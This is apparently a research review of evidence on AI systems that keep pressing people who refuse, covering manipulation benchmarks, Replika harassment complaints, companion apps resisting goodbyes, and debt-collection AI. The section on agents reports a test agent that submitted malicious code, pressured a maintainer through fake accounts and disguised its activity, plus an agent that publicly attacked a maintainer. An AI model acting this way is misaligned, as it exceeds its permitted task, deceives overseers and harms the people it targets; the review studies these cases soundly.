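Human ratings only moderately support the scores in *CogManip*. Fourteen annotators scored 1,680 dialogues, and their totals correlated with the judge's at 0.459 after the researchers adjusted for differences in scoring habits. Some annotators' raw totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40.

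In a further experiment, the researchers gave two models goals such as keeping the conversation going or steering the user towards one option. DeepSeek-V3.2's average score rose by 0.70 points for Dependency and 0.36 for Emotional Blackmail. GPT-5.4's strategies changed somewhat, but its users resisted just as well. A company with such goals might also want its chatbot to keep repeating an offer, but the benchmark would record the repetition only if the chatbot used one of the listed strategies at the same time.

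### Foot-in-the-door, one sentence at a time

One category in *Persuasion for Good*, foot-in-the-door, is cumulative by definition. The persuader makes a small request first and a larger one once the person has agreed. But the annotators labelled individual sentences, so they had to assign a tactic made of several requests to a single sentence. Labelling sentences was reasonable, since half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings.

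In the published examples, the labeled sentences mention small amounts. One is "even a small help is a lot", and another is the claim that a dollar a day can feed a child for a month. Either could appear in a conversation where nobody asks for more.

The paper prints one annotated conversation that does contain an escalation. The labels on its main steps, in order, are as follows.

| What the persuader does | Label |
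|---|---|
| Asks for a small percentage of the other person's pay | Proposition of donation |
| Raises the possibility of the other person giving the full 30 cents | Self-modelling |
| Remarks that a small sum can mean a lot in poorer countries | Foot-in-the-door |
| Asks whether they will both donate everything | Donation confirmation |

The three requests grow from a small percentage to the full amount, but they all have other labels. The foot-in-the-door label is on a remark that asks for nothing. Someone searching the dataset for this tactic would find that remark and miss the escalating requests around it.

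The annotators applied the scheme fairly consistently, with agreement above 0.70 for every category, but two other results suggest that the foot-in-the-door label doesn't measure that tactic. If it marked small first requests, it should be concentrated early in conversations, but it is spread fairly evenly. A classifier trained on the labels also confused foot-in-the-door with logical appeals, for example when a persuader wrote that even five cents could help save a child's life.

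Giving the classifier the other person's previous message raised its accuracy only from 74.3 to 74.4 per cent. One message is far too little context for recognising a series of requests. The other labels in the same scheme would help more than a larger dataset. Annotators marked propositions of donation, coded the other person's replies separately, and recorded whether that person agreed and how much they intended to give. A researcher could go through the propositions in order and check whether they grew after each agreement. This would find escalation without asking annotators to recognise foot-in-the-door in a single sentence.

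### Conversations that never reach an annotator

Some conversations never reach annotators. Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, so researchers who build datasets tend to search for likely cases first. They can only search for the kinds of manipulation they have in mind.

*MentalManip* contains 4,000 dialogues, drawn from about 220,000 exchanges in 617 film scripts. To find them, the researchers searched for 175 phrases they associated with manipulators, such as "you are too sensitive" and "you would do it if you love me". They also trained a classifier on dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged and the researchers had checked by hand. A dialogue in which someone politely offers the same thing six times is unlikely to contain any of those phrases, so it would have had a poor chance of being included.

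Three annotators then read each dialogue and chose up to three techniques from a list of 11: denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalisation, playing the victim, playing the servant, shaming or belittlement, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and persuasion or seduction. None of the definitions mentions repetition. Persuasion or seduction covers using charm, emotional appeals or logical reasoning to make someone lower their defences, which is broad enough to include some persistent requests. The dinner-planning chatbot's comparison with a takeaway meal might qualify as logical reasoning, but so would a single good argument from a chatbot that never raised the subject again.

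An example in the paper has the same problem. One character says they are scared, and another keeps telling them there is nothing to worry about. The annotator chose "persuasion or seduction" and recorded the victim as naive. The annotation doesn't record that the second character kept pushing after the first said they were scared, which many readers would consider the worst part.

Khanna and colleagues used the same 11 techniques to label 220 dialogues, roughly half of them manipulative. A language model first searched *Survivor* transcripts for one technique at a time, and separately for conversations with no manipulation. Human annotators then labelled the results. A conversation whose only fault was persistence would match none of the techniques and could easily end up among the non-manipulative dialogues. Anyone testing a detector on this dataset would then mark the detector correct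 for calling that conversation harmless.

The five annotators often disagreed even about the listed techniques. On average, only 2.6 of them agreed on dialogues labelled as persuasion or seduction, and 1.8 on those labelled as accusation. The overall kappa was 0.429, which counts as moderate agreement.

### Where persistence does appear

The clearest case of persistence is "ignoring users' intent to exit", one of six tactics in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. The researchers analysed 1,000 replies to farewells, 200 from each of five companion apps, and classed 374 (37.4 per cent) as manipulative. The tactic appeared in 12 of those 374 (3.21 per cent). A sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

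Besides these twelve replies, the rest of the 37.4 per cent is also relevant to persistence in one sense. The researchers chose to study replies sent after the user had said goodbye, when the user's wishes were already clear. A reply that put emotional pressure on the user to respond, as 19.79 per cent of the manipulative ones did, was therefore also an attempt to continue after the user had decided to stop. But a label on one reply doesn't show whether the app would have let the user go after a second goodbye. Later sections describe two further codebooks, one for user reviews of Replika and a 28-code inventory for delusional conversations.

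Tests that consist of one prompt and one answer can't record repetition. Akbulut and colleagues list *DarkBench* (2025) among these. *DarkBench* tests for manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and tactics for retaining users. Such a test may detect a chatbot trying to keep a user from leaving, but it can't show whether the chatbot has already tried several times.

ChatbotManip, a 2025 dataset by Contro and colleagues, uses longer conversations and covers eight manipulation strategies in four everyday scenarios. *CogManip* groups it with benchmarks whose coverage of strategies is incomplete. *CogManip* itself lists 15 strategies, but persistence is not among them.

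Liu and colleagues come closest to recording refusals directly. In their simulations, the persuading model must put a marker before every request, and the other model must mark its answer as an acceptance or a rejection. An acceptance ends the conversation, but after a rejection the persuader can keep trying until the 15-turn limit. A short script could therefore count how many times the persuader tried again after a refusal, without annotators having to interpret anything.

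To measure manipulation, the study instead had an LLM judge score each of 15 unethical strategies as 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was unclear and 2 if the evidence was clear. A persuader that clearly uses guilt once gets the same score as one that uses it in every message. The researchers found from these scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. The scores don't measure how many times the model asked again after being turned down.

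The researchers counted a model as properly refusing an unethical task only if it stood by its answer even when the user kept insisting. They did not apply a similar test to the persuading model, such as checking whether it accepted a refusal from the person it was trying to persuade.

They chose a limit of 15 turns because most messages after that point were repetitive and irrelevant to persuasion. The limit suits a study of which strategies a model uses, since few new ones are likely to appear after that, but a study of attrition would need to keep the repetitive messages.

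## Do AI systems keep pressing people who have refused?

Some do. Users of the companion app Replika complained for years that it kept making sexual advances after they had told it to stop, and several other companion apps try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. In 2026, AI agents also pressured people who decide which code goes into a software project. These cases are good evidence that the behaviour happens in practice, but nobody can calculate from them how often an ordinary user will encounter it.

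### Complaints about Replika

The most direct evidence comes from app-store reviews of Replika. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected these reviews from the US Google Play Store and narrowed them down in steps.

| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| English reviews, September 2017 to October 2023 | 154,315 |
| Between 6 and 68 tokens (words or parts of words) long | 102,585 |
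| Negative, according to a sentiment classifier | 35,105 |
| About sexual harassment, according to GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,040 |
| Confirmed by human annotators | 800 |

The researchers then wrote a codebook with 13 codes, seven of them for the circumstances of the harassment. They applied "Persistent Misbehavior" to 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1 per cent) and "Breakdown of Safety Measures" to 85 (10.6 per cent). A review could have both codes, so the two together cover between 177 and 262 reviews. Another 317 were too vague for the annotators to tell what had happened. In the last practice round, the two annotators' kappa scores ranged from 0.64 to 1. One of them then coded the remaining reviews alone.

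Persistence was easy to code here because a review sums up a user's whole relationship with the chatbot. One user wrote that the chatbot "attempted to have sex with me after I said no several times". (The researchers reworded the reviews slightly so that nobody could search for them.) From that sentence, an annotator learns what the chatbot was trying to do, that the user refused more than once, and that it tried again afterwards. Labels on single turns would have recorded only the request.

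But the annotator has to rely on the user's account, because there is no transcript to check. "Several times" could mean three refusals in an hour or thirty over a month.

The code also does not require that the user refused. It is defined as "persistent actions that are deemed inappropriate", and in one published example the user complains of constant requests for sex but does not mention saying no. The 177 reviews are therefore complaints about persistence, and an unknown share of them describe a refusal. The code for failed safety measures does require that the user tried to correct or manage the chatbot.

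In those 85 reviews, users refused in several ways. Some typed "stop". Others downvoted the chatbot's messages, which was supposed to steer it away from similar ones. Others relied on the relationship setting, which let them choose a friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner. One user picked "brother" so that the chatbot wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. Choosing a setting for this reason is a refusal that should hold in every later session. But neither settings nor downvotes appear in the transcript, so an annotator who reads only that could miss that the user had objected.

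None of these figures is a rate of harassment among users. Drexel University's press release for the study, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, attributes persistent disregard for boundaries to "22% of users", but the figure is 22 per cent (177) of 800 reviews that the researchers had selected as complaints of sexual harassment. Those 177 are about one in 870 of all the reviews collected, which isn't a rate among users either, because people choose whether to write a review, and angry people have more reason to. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, and the reviews don't show how many of them turned down an advance.

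The selection of reviews could also have missed cases. The researchers dropped the longest reviews to save money, and a user with a long story of repeated refusals may well have written one. They also dropped reviews with a positive tone, including any from users who loved the app but wished it would stop flirting. They checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged and found 240 false alarms, but they did not check the ones it had passed over. People who eventually gave in may also be less likely to complain than people who held out, in which case pressure that worked would be the least likely to appear in reviews.

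The evidence is also old. Replika's developers used GPT-2 from March 2020, had access to GPT-3 from that June until about January 2021, and by August 2021 were using their own version of GPT-2. Today's models follow a conversation far better, so the reviews are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would miss or ignore a "no".

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* does not rely on self-selected complaints, because the researchers collected the chatbots' replies themselves. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times with each of six apps, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats wouldn't affect the result.

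| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The most common tactic, in 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21 per cent, the companion implied that it would suffer if the user left. About 16 per cent offered some benefit for staying, such as a selfie or one more thing to say, and 13 per cent used the language of physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

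The 37.4 per cent average for the first five apps applies only to conversations in which the user says goodbye, and most people close the app without doing so. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 23.2 per cent of those with the old chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5 per cent of those with Flourish, and 11.8 per cent of those from an earlier experiment with a companion based on GPT-4. If users of the five apps said goodbye at similar rates, roughly 4 to 9 per cent of their conversations would contain a manipulative reply to a farewell. This is a crude estimate, since the apps differ and people say goodbye much more often after long conversations.

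These figures cover only the first attempt to keep a user from leaving, but a follow-up experiment came closer to recording a second. In it, 1,161 US adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. After the other four replies, they sent between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

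The researchers told these participants when to say goodbye, so staying a little longer may have inconvenienced them less than it would someone who needed to be elsewhere. The next section covers whether repeated pushes would have kept them even longer.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again after the manipulative reply. In 75.4 per cent of them, the participant said once more that they were leaving. One could count repeated pressure after refusal from this point, and at least one participant did face a series of pleas, including "I fear being left alone again". But the annotators coded only how the participants reacted, not how often the chatbot tried again after the second goodbye.

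### Unprompted messages and closing offers

A companion app that sends the first message can press people who have stopped replying, but the evidence on this is much thinner. Namvarpour and colleagues cite one researcher's personal account of unsolicited messages from Replika despite clear boundaries. They also quote a user who was invited to view blurred lingerie pictures because the companion "missed me", although the two had exchanged only six messages. That prompt came mid-conversation, so it was an ordinary sales offer worded as if the user had been away. Neither example shows how often companions contact people who have gone quiet, or whether they stop when asked. To find out, a researcher would need the app's notifications as well as its chats.

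Frequent offers at the end of a chatbot's replies are not in themselves evidence that it keeps pressing people who have refused. The nearest evidence is the "before you go" reply, which did keep people in the conversation, but it came after a goodbye and withheld something to make them curious. An assistant that finishes a recipe by offering to write a shopping list does neither. The user may want the list, and if she ignores the offer and asks about something else, she hasn't refused it. A better test than counting all such offers would be to tell the assistant to stop making them and count how many it makes afterwards, in the same session and in later ones.

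### Agents and software maintainers

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can also press people who never chose to talk to it. The clearest case came in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute gave several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting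 harm.

An annotator who grouped messages by account could miss this kind of pressure. If four accounts each post one supportive comment, they look like four people who each asked once. Only someone who knows that one agent wrote all four comments can see the repetition. AISI could tell from the agent's own records, but the maintainer had only the comments.

The incident is well documented but hard to generalise from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but according to AISI, these came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The model also repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. Mythos 5 may not be unique, since AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that a later OpenAI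 model also created fake identities, in scenarios where every other party was simulated.

In February 2026, outside any test, an AI agent reacted differently to another maintainer's refusal. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, a tool for operating AI agents, had proposed a small change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's account that the agent then wrote and published an angry article about him. Willison (2026) adds that the agent replied to the closed request with a link to the article. The agent later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

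After a clear refusal, the agent moved the argument from a code review to a public attack on the reviewer's character. A count of repeated requests would have missed that. The case isn't attrition, because it involved only one refusal and one response.

### Why a system keeps going

When a chatbot repeats a request that someone has already refused, the person usually can't tell why. The repetition has at least four possible causes, and they need different remedies.

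| Source | How the repeats arise | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff build the repeated request into the product, for example as a sales prompt | Many users get the same wording, and it changes when the company updates the app |
| Training | The company rewards replies that keep people talking, and the model learns to press | The wording varies, and the behaviour appears without any instruction |
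| Operator's instruction | A business or individual gives a finished model something to sell or achieve | The behaviour stops when the operator deletes the instruction |
| Unregistered refusal | The model no longer has access to the refusal, or misreads it | The model can't report the refusal when someone asks about it |

Replika's persistence probably had more than one source. The blurred pictures that came with a subscription offer seem deliberate, since several users describe much the same prompt. Complaints also rose and fell with the company's decisions. They surged around September 2022, when the app's avatars began to send selfies, and peaked that December at just under 3 per cent of the month's reviews. They fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The company was therefore able to reduce the behaviour, but this doesn't mean that anyone had intended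 it, because restricting sexual content would reduce unwanted advances whatever their source.

Training may explain the advances that weren't attempts to sell something. Afsaneh Razi, one of the researchers, argues in Drexel University's press release that the company was probably training the model on its users' data without screening out harmful interactions. The company's chief executive had said that its version of GPT-2 was fine-tuned on user feedback. If users who enjoy flirting upvote it and those who dislike it delete the app, most votes will favour flirting. A model trained on those votes will flirt with new users too, including those who say no. This could happen without anyone at the company deciding that the model should ignore refusals. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it because they worked from reviews.

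Engagement incentives could also explain the results on farewells. The five apps with manipulative replies make more money when people stay longer. Flourish, which had none, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. But one app is a weak comparison, and Flourish differs from the others in more than its incentives. On some of the other apps, users create the characters, so a possessive reply might come from the way a user wrote the character.

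A further experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* suggests why such incentives could be hard to correct. The researchers showed 1,137 people a goodbye and one of the replies, then measured on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 for the reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm, 46 for a neutral reply, and 43 for "before you go", which had kept people talking longest in the earlier experiment. A company that trained its model to maximise time in the app would therefore reinforce this tactic and get little warning from users that anything was wrong.

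Operators can also cause persistence by setting a goal without saying when to give up. The AISI agent was instructed to complete a task, and nobody told it whether it could deceive or pressure people. AISI lists the agent's persistent pursuit of its goal as one cause of its behavior, along with the difficulty of the task and errors in some of the instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. A shop does something similar when it gives its chatbot a sales target but no rule about refusals. A scammer who tells a chatbot to keep a victim talking for days asks for persistence directly.

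The most innocent explanation for a chatbot's continued advances is that it failed to register the refusal, and this fits some of the Replika reviews. One user had said that she had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, and the chatbot made sexual remarks on the second day. It may have lost the information. Poor memory is a much less convincing explanation when the advance comes straight after a "no", although a weak model might still take the "no" as part of a role-play.

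Newer models can fail to act on information they already have. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

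With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack was harmful and outside the limits of the task. Yet with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar but smaller gap between what they said and what they did.

The additions were facts and instructions in a summary, not a person's refusal. But researchers could adapt the method to a chatbot that keeps offering a paid plan. They would make two copies of the conversation just after the user declines, ask the model in one copy whether she wants the plan, and let the other continue. If the model answers in the first copy that she doesn't want the plan but offers it again in the second, improving its memory won't solve the problem.

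## Does repeated asking wear people down, and does it help that an AI never tires?

Asking people a second time often works, but there is little evidence that a long series of requests wears them down. Most experiments stop after two requests, and the second is usually smaller than the first or asks for something else. There is also little evidence that an AI persuades better because it never tires. Two language models lost most of their lead over human persuaders within ten questions, and AI debt collectors that kept calling for a year still recovered less money than people did. But these systems differed from people in several ways, so the results don't show what persistence alone adds.

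### Why someone might agree after saying no

Refusing someone is uncomfortable, and saying yes ends the discomfort. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (2014), Newark, Flynn and Bohns had 19 Stanford students ask 285 strangers first to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then to post a letter at a post office no more than 50 yards out of their way. The students predicted that 18 per cent of the people who refused the questionnaire would agree to post the letter, but 43 per cent did, a higher rate than the 33 per cent who had agreed to the questionnaire.

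This is surprising, because people who turn down one small favour should be less helpful than average. But the students never made the letter request on its own. It may have been the easier favour for people already walking towards the post office, even though a separate group had rated the two favours as about equally large.

In a further study, 101 people recalled a favour that someone had either granted or refused, and imagined a second request between the same two people. Those who had refused rated the discomfort of saying no again at 4.21 out of 7, while people on the asking side guessed only 2.72. This helps to explain why people who ask for favours give up too early. But people who had granted the first favour expected at least as much discomfort (4.89) at refusing the second. The first refusal had therefore not made the next one harder, although saying no again was still uncomfortable.

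These were also favours between people, and a user may feel little discomfort about refusing a chatbot.

In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 by asking students to work with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. All of them refused, but half then agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Among students asked only about the zoo trip, 17 per cent agreed. This may be because people feel obliged to answer a concession with one of their own, or because they feel guilty about having refused.

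The effect seems to depend on timing. In another field experiment, people who had just refused a large request were more likely to accept a moderate one. When the moderate request came seven to ten days later, the earlier refusal made them less likely to agree. A chatbot that follows a refusal with a smaller request might therefore be more likely to get agreement if it asks in the same session, but less likely if it waits a week.

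A persuader can also use a refusal to work out what to say next. *Don’t Take No For An Answer* summarises two experiments by Boster and colleagues on asking "why not?" after someone refuses. In the first, 60 per cent of people complied, compared with 20 per cent for door-in-the-face. In the second, on the street, the figures were 50 and 36 per cent. The second experiment had only 67 participants for four techniques, so the gap amounts to two or three people. Compliance with one of the other techniques fell from 45 per cent in the first experiment to 13 per cent in the second, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

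Boster and colleagues wondered whether repeated requests convey urgency and make people feel guilty or sympathetic. Repeated asking may also work without pressure. Someone who says "I'm busy until three" may be happy to help at four, and the persuader only learns this by asking. Similarly, each new wording or answer from a chatbot, like the free week in the dinner example, gives the user another chance to agree without being worn down.

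Repetition can also make claims more believable. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even when it is false. In experiments published in 2021, Hassan and Barber repeated trivia statements up to 27 times. The second exposure raised belief the most, and later ones added less and less. A chatbot that often mentions how much money its paid plan saves could make that claim more believable. But "would you like to sign up?" is neither true nor false, so familiarity may strengthen the sales pitch without explaining why someone gives in to the request.

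The theory closest to the everyday idea of wearing someone down has held up worst. In the 1990s, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, which would mean that each time a user refuses an offer, they have less strength to refuse the next. In their best-known experiment, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than people who hadn't had to resist it.

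Large replications found almost no effect. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues tested the theory in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues found an effect of 0.06 in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. Neither result was distinguishable from zero. The participants did short laboratory tasks, so people may still be easier to persuade at the end of an exhausting day. But there is no longer a good reason to expect six polite offers to use up anyone's willpower.

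### Annoyance, defiance and leaving

Pressure can also strengthen a refusal. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term reactance in 1966 for the urge to protect one's freedom when someone seems to threaten it. People may act on that urge by refusing more firmly or doing the opposite of what the other person wants. Reactance would make a tenth request less likely to succeed than the first. Annoyance can have a similar effect without any defiance, because annoyed people stop listening.

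Some of the clearest evidence comes from fundraising. For *The hidden costs of nudging* (2016), Damgaard and Gravert worked with a Danish charity that e-mailed about 17,000 past donors to ask for money, then sent a random half of them a reminder a week later. The reminder raised donations by 66 per cent and unsubscriptions by 76 per cent, according to Gravert's article *The Hidden Costs of Reminders* in Behavioral Scientist. Because people who unsubscribed gave much less afterwards, the reminder's long-run gain was about a third smaller than it first appeared.

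Damgaard and Gravert also estimated that the annoyance of a reminder is equivalent to losing $2.35 for each person who doesn't give, while the charity gains a net $0.18 per potential donor. The first figure depends heavily on their model's assumptions, but it suggests how a sender can profit from messages that leave most recipients slightly worse off.

The higher donations don't show that anyone was worn down. Most people who ignored the first e-mail had not refused, and many had probably forgotten. In the charity's earlier campaigns, donations jumped on the day of an e-mail and dropped to nearly zero straight afterwards. A reminder is useful to someone who meant to give but forgot.

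The unsubscriptions don't prove reactance either. In a second experiment with 43,000 past donors, the charity told one group that it would send only one e-mail in the next three months. Fewer people in that group unsubscribed than in a group that expected the usual monthly e-mail. Donors seem to have considered how many more requests they would receive, a more practical reason for leaving than defiance.

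Companion apps that try to keep users from leaving face the same trade-off. The experiment on farewells described earlier tested only one attempt to keep the user, so it can't show whether a second or third would have kept people longer. The most effective reply, which hinted that the companion had one more thing to say, might work several times in a row, or it might stop working as soon as what followed turned out to be dull.

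### What ten attempts would add

Suppose that every offer has a 5 per cent chance of success, regardless of what happened before. The chance that at least one of $n$ offers succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an offer has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted each time ($p$ = 0.05) and a chatbot makes it ten times ($n$ = 10), the chance that the person accepts at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

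The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a refusal neither affects the next attempt nor reveals anything about the person. The table shows what happens when that assumption fails. The first offer succeeds 5 per cent of the time in every row.

| What happens | Agree within 3 offers | Agree within 10 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Every offer has a 5% chance | 14% | 40% |
| Half of users never agree, and the others have a 10% chance each time | 14% | 33% |
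| Every offer has a 5% chance, but a tenth of those who refuse leave for good each time | 13% | 27% |
| The chance halves after each refusal | 9% | 10% |
| 5% agree at once, and nobody else ever does | 5% | 5% |

If a human salesperson would stop after three offers, the difference between the two columns is what a chatbot gains by continuing. The gain is 26 percentage points if the attempts are independent, but only about one point if each refusal halves the chance of success. In the second case, the total chance of success would stay below 10 per cent even after a million more offers.

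The percentages in the row where people leave also don't show how many users the operator loses. After ten offers, 27 of every 100 users have agreed, 21 are still refusing, and 52 have left. An operator that looks only at sales per remaining user could miss that it has lost half of its customers.

These cases would be hard to tell apart in chatbot logs. In the second row, the success rate falls from 5 per cent on the first offer to 2.8 per cent on the tenth, although nobody's resistance has changed. As the people who are open to persuasion say yes, those who never will make up a growing share of the rest. A falling success rate therefore does not prove that people become more resistant.

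Repeated requests can also work better than the independence assumption predicts. In the experiment with the letter, the second request did better than the first, and if that pattern continued, the result would exceed 40 per cent. But no experiment described here followed people through ten requests for the same thing, so the table shows only how much the result depends on whether repeated asking makes people more or less likely to agree.

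### Language models over repeated attempts

The experiments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* come closer to a long series of persuasion attempts. People took a ten-question quiz while a human or AI persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted. The researchers fitted a straight line to the share of people who followed the persuader on each question.

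| Model | Lead over human persuaders at question 1 | Change per question | Implied lead at question 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 13 points | −1.0 | About 4 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | About 7 points | −0.8 | About 0 |

Human persuaders showed no significant change. DeepSeek took part in a separate study without human persuaders, so its comparison is less secure than Claude's.

The researchers checked whether the models had begun to repeat themselves. About 44.5 per cent of the words in Claude's messages had already appeared in its messages to the same person, compared with 43.4 per cent for humans, and the overlap grew faster for humans. However, a language model grader found more repetitive phrasing and rhetoric in the AI conversations. People may have grown used to a recognisable style even though the words were new.

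The evidence better supports the explanation that people became harder to persuade once they caught the persuader arguing for a wrong answer. Claude's success fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but by only 0.45 points, which could be chance, when it argued for right ones. DeepSeek's results were similar. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed it 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. The equivalent figure for human persuaders barely changed.

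Some of Claude's drop may have occurred because people who know one answer well may know others too. But that should have lowered the human persuaders' figure as well. It seems more likely that quiz takers learned to distrust the AI. If so, each further attempt gave it another chance to lose credibility.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied repeated exposure to an AI adviser, with and without evidence of its mistakes. Students first answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with the adviser, which argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another.

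| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Its success also showed no clear trend over the earlier conversations. With feedback, the success of the adviser that was always wrong fell from 56 per cent in the first conversation to 35 per cent in the fourth. So repeated exposure alone neither wore people down nor made them more resistant. They became more resistant when they found out that the adviser was unreliable.

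The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, which made persuasion easy. In a third experiment, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, the adviser that had been right persuaded 67 per cent of students, and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

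The difficulty of the questions may explain why this result differs from that of the quiz experiment, in which people seem to have worked out for themselves that the AI was unreliable. It's hard to catch an adviser's mistakes without knowing the answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right, while the students averaged 49 per cent on the first two sets of reasoning questions, no better than guessing.

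Longer conversations were not more persuasive. In the experiment without feedback, each additional message was associated with a slightly lower chance of success, and in the third experiment Jones and colleagues found no relationship between length and success. But stubborn people probably argue for longer, so this doesn't show that extra messages made people harder to persuade.

In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, while human advisers did so 65 per cent of the time. In the first conversation, the rates were already 83 and 50 per cent. Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz was also largest at the start. Stamina can't explain either lead, because the humans would not have tired that early.

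### Debt collectors that don't stop calling

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a telephone system that a Chinese online lender used to chase late payments. The system comes close to separating tirelessness from fluency, because it never tired but could only recognise speech, sort each reply into one of seven categories, and answer from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. The scripts stayed the same however late the payment was. The researchers compared the system's results with those of human callers in two ways.

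The first comparison used a company rule that kept debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less still to repay with the AI, while human callers took over larger ones by the sixth day. The researchers compared debts just above and just below that limit. In the second comparison, the company randomly assigned borrowers with larger debts either to human callers throughout, or to the AI until the fifth day and to humans from then on. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less of the overdue amount the company had recovered in the AI group.

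| Days late | AI throughout | AI until day 5, then humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | Not reported | 12 |
| 10 | Not reported | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

The early figures in the middle column understate the AI's disadvantage, because the AI also handled most of the debts just above the limit for the first few days.

The fall from 9 to 5 points is the best evidence here that persistence works. Human callers made far fewer calls as the months passed, but the AI kept calling each borrower almost twice a day for the whole year. Choi and colleagues think this could have helped it catch up.

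The AI might also have narrowed the gap for other reasons. The human callers had collected most of what they would get by day 30, while the AI had more unpaid debts left to collect. The company also passed some of the AI's debts to human agencies after day 25. The gap still hadn't closed after a year of calls.

The number of calls also doesn't explain why humans did better at the start. Humans called more often than the AI in the early days, so the researchers tested whether frequency mattered. They could fairly compare human callers who phoned often with those who phoned rarely, because the company assigned borrowers to them at random. The number of calls per day had no clear relationship with the money recovered on the first day of contact. Shorter gaps between calls helped a little, but they accounted for only about 1.7 of the 8.8 points that separated the AI from humans that day.

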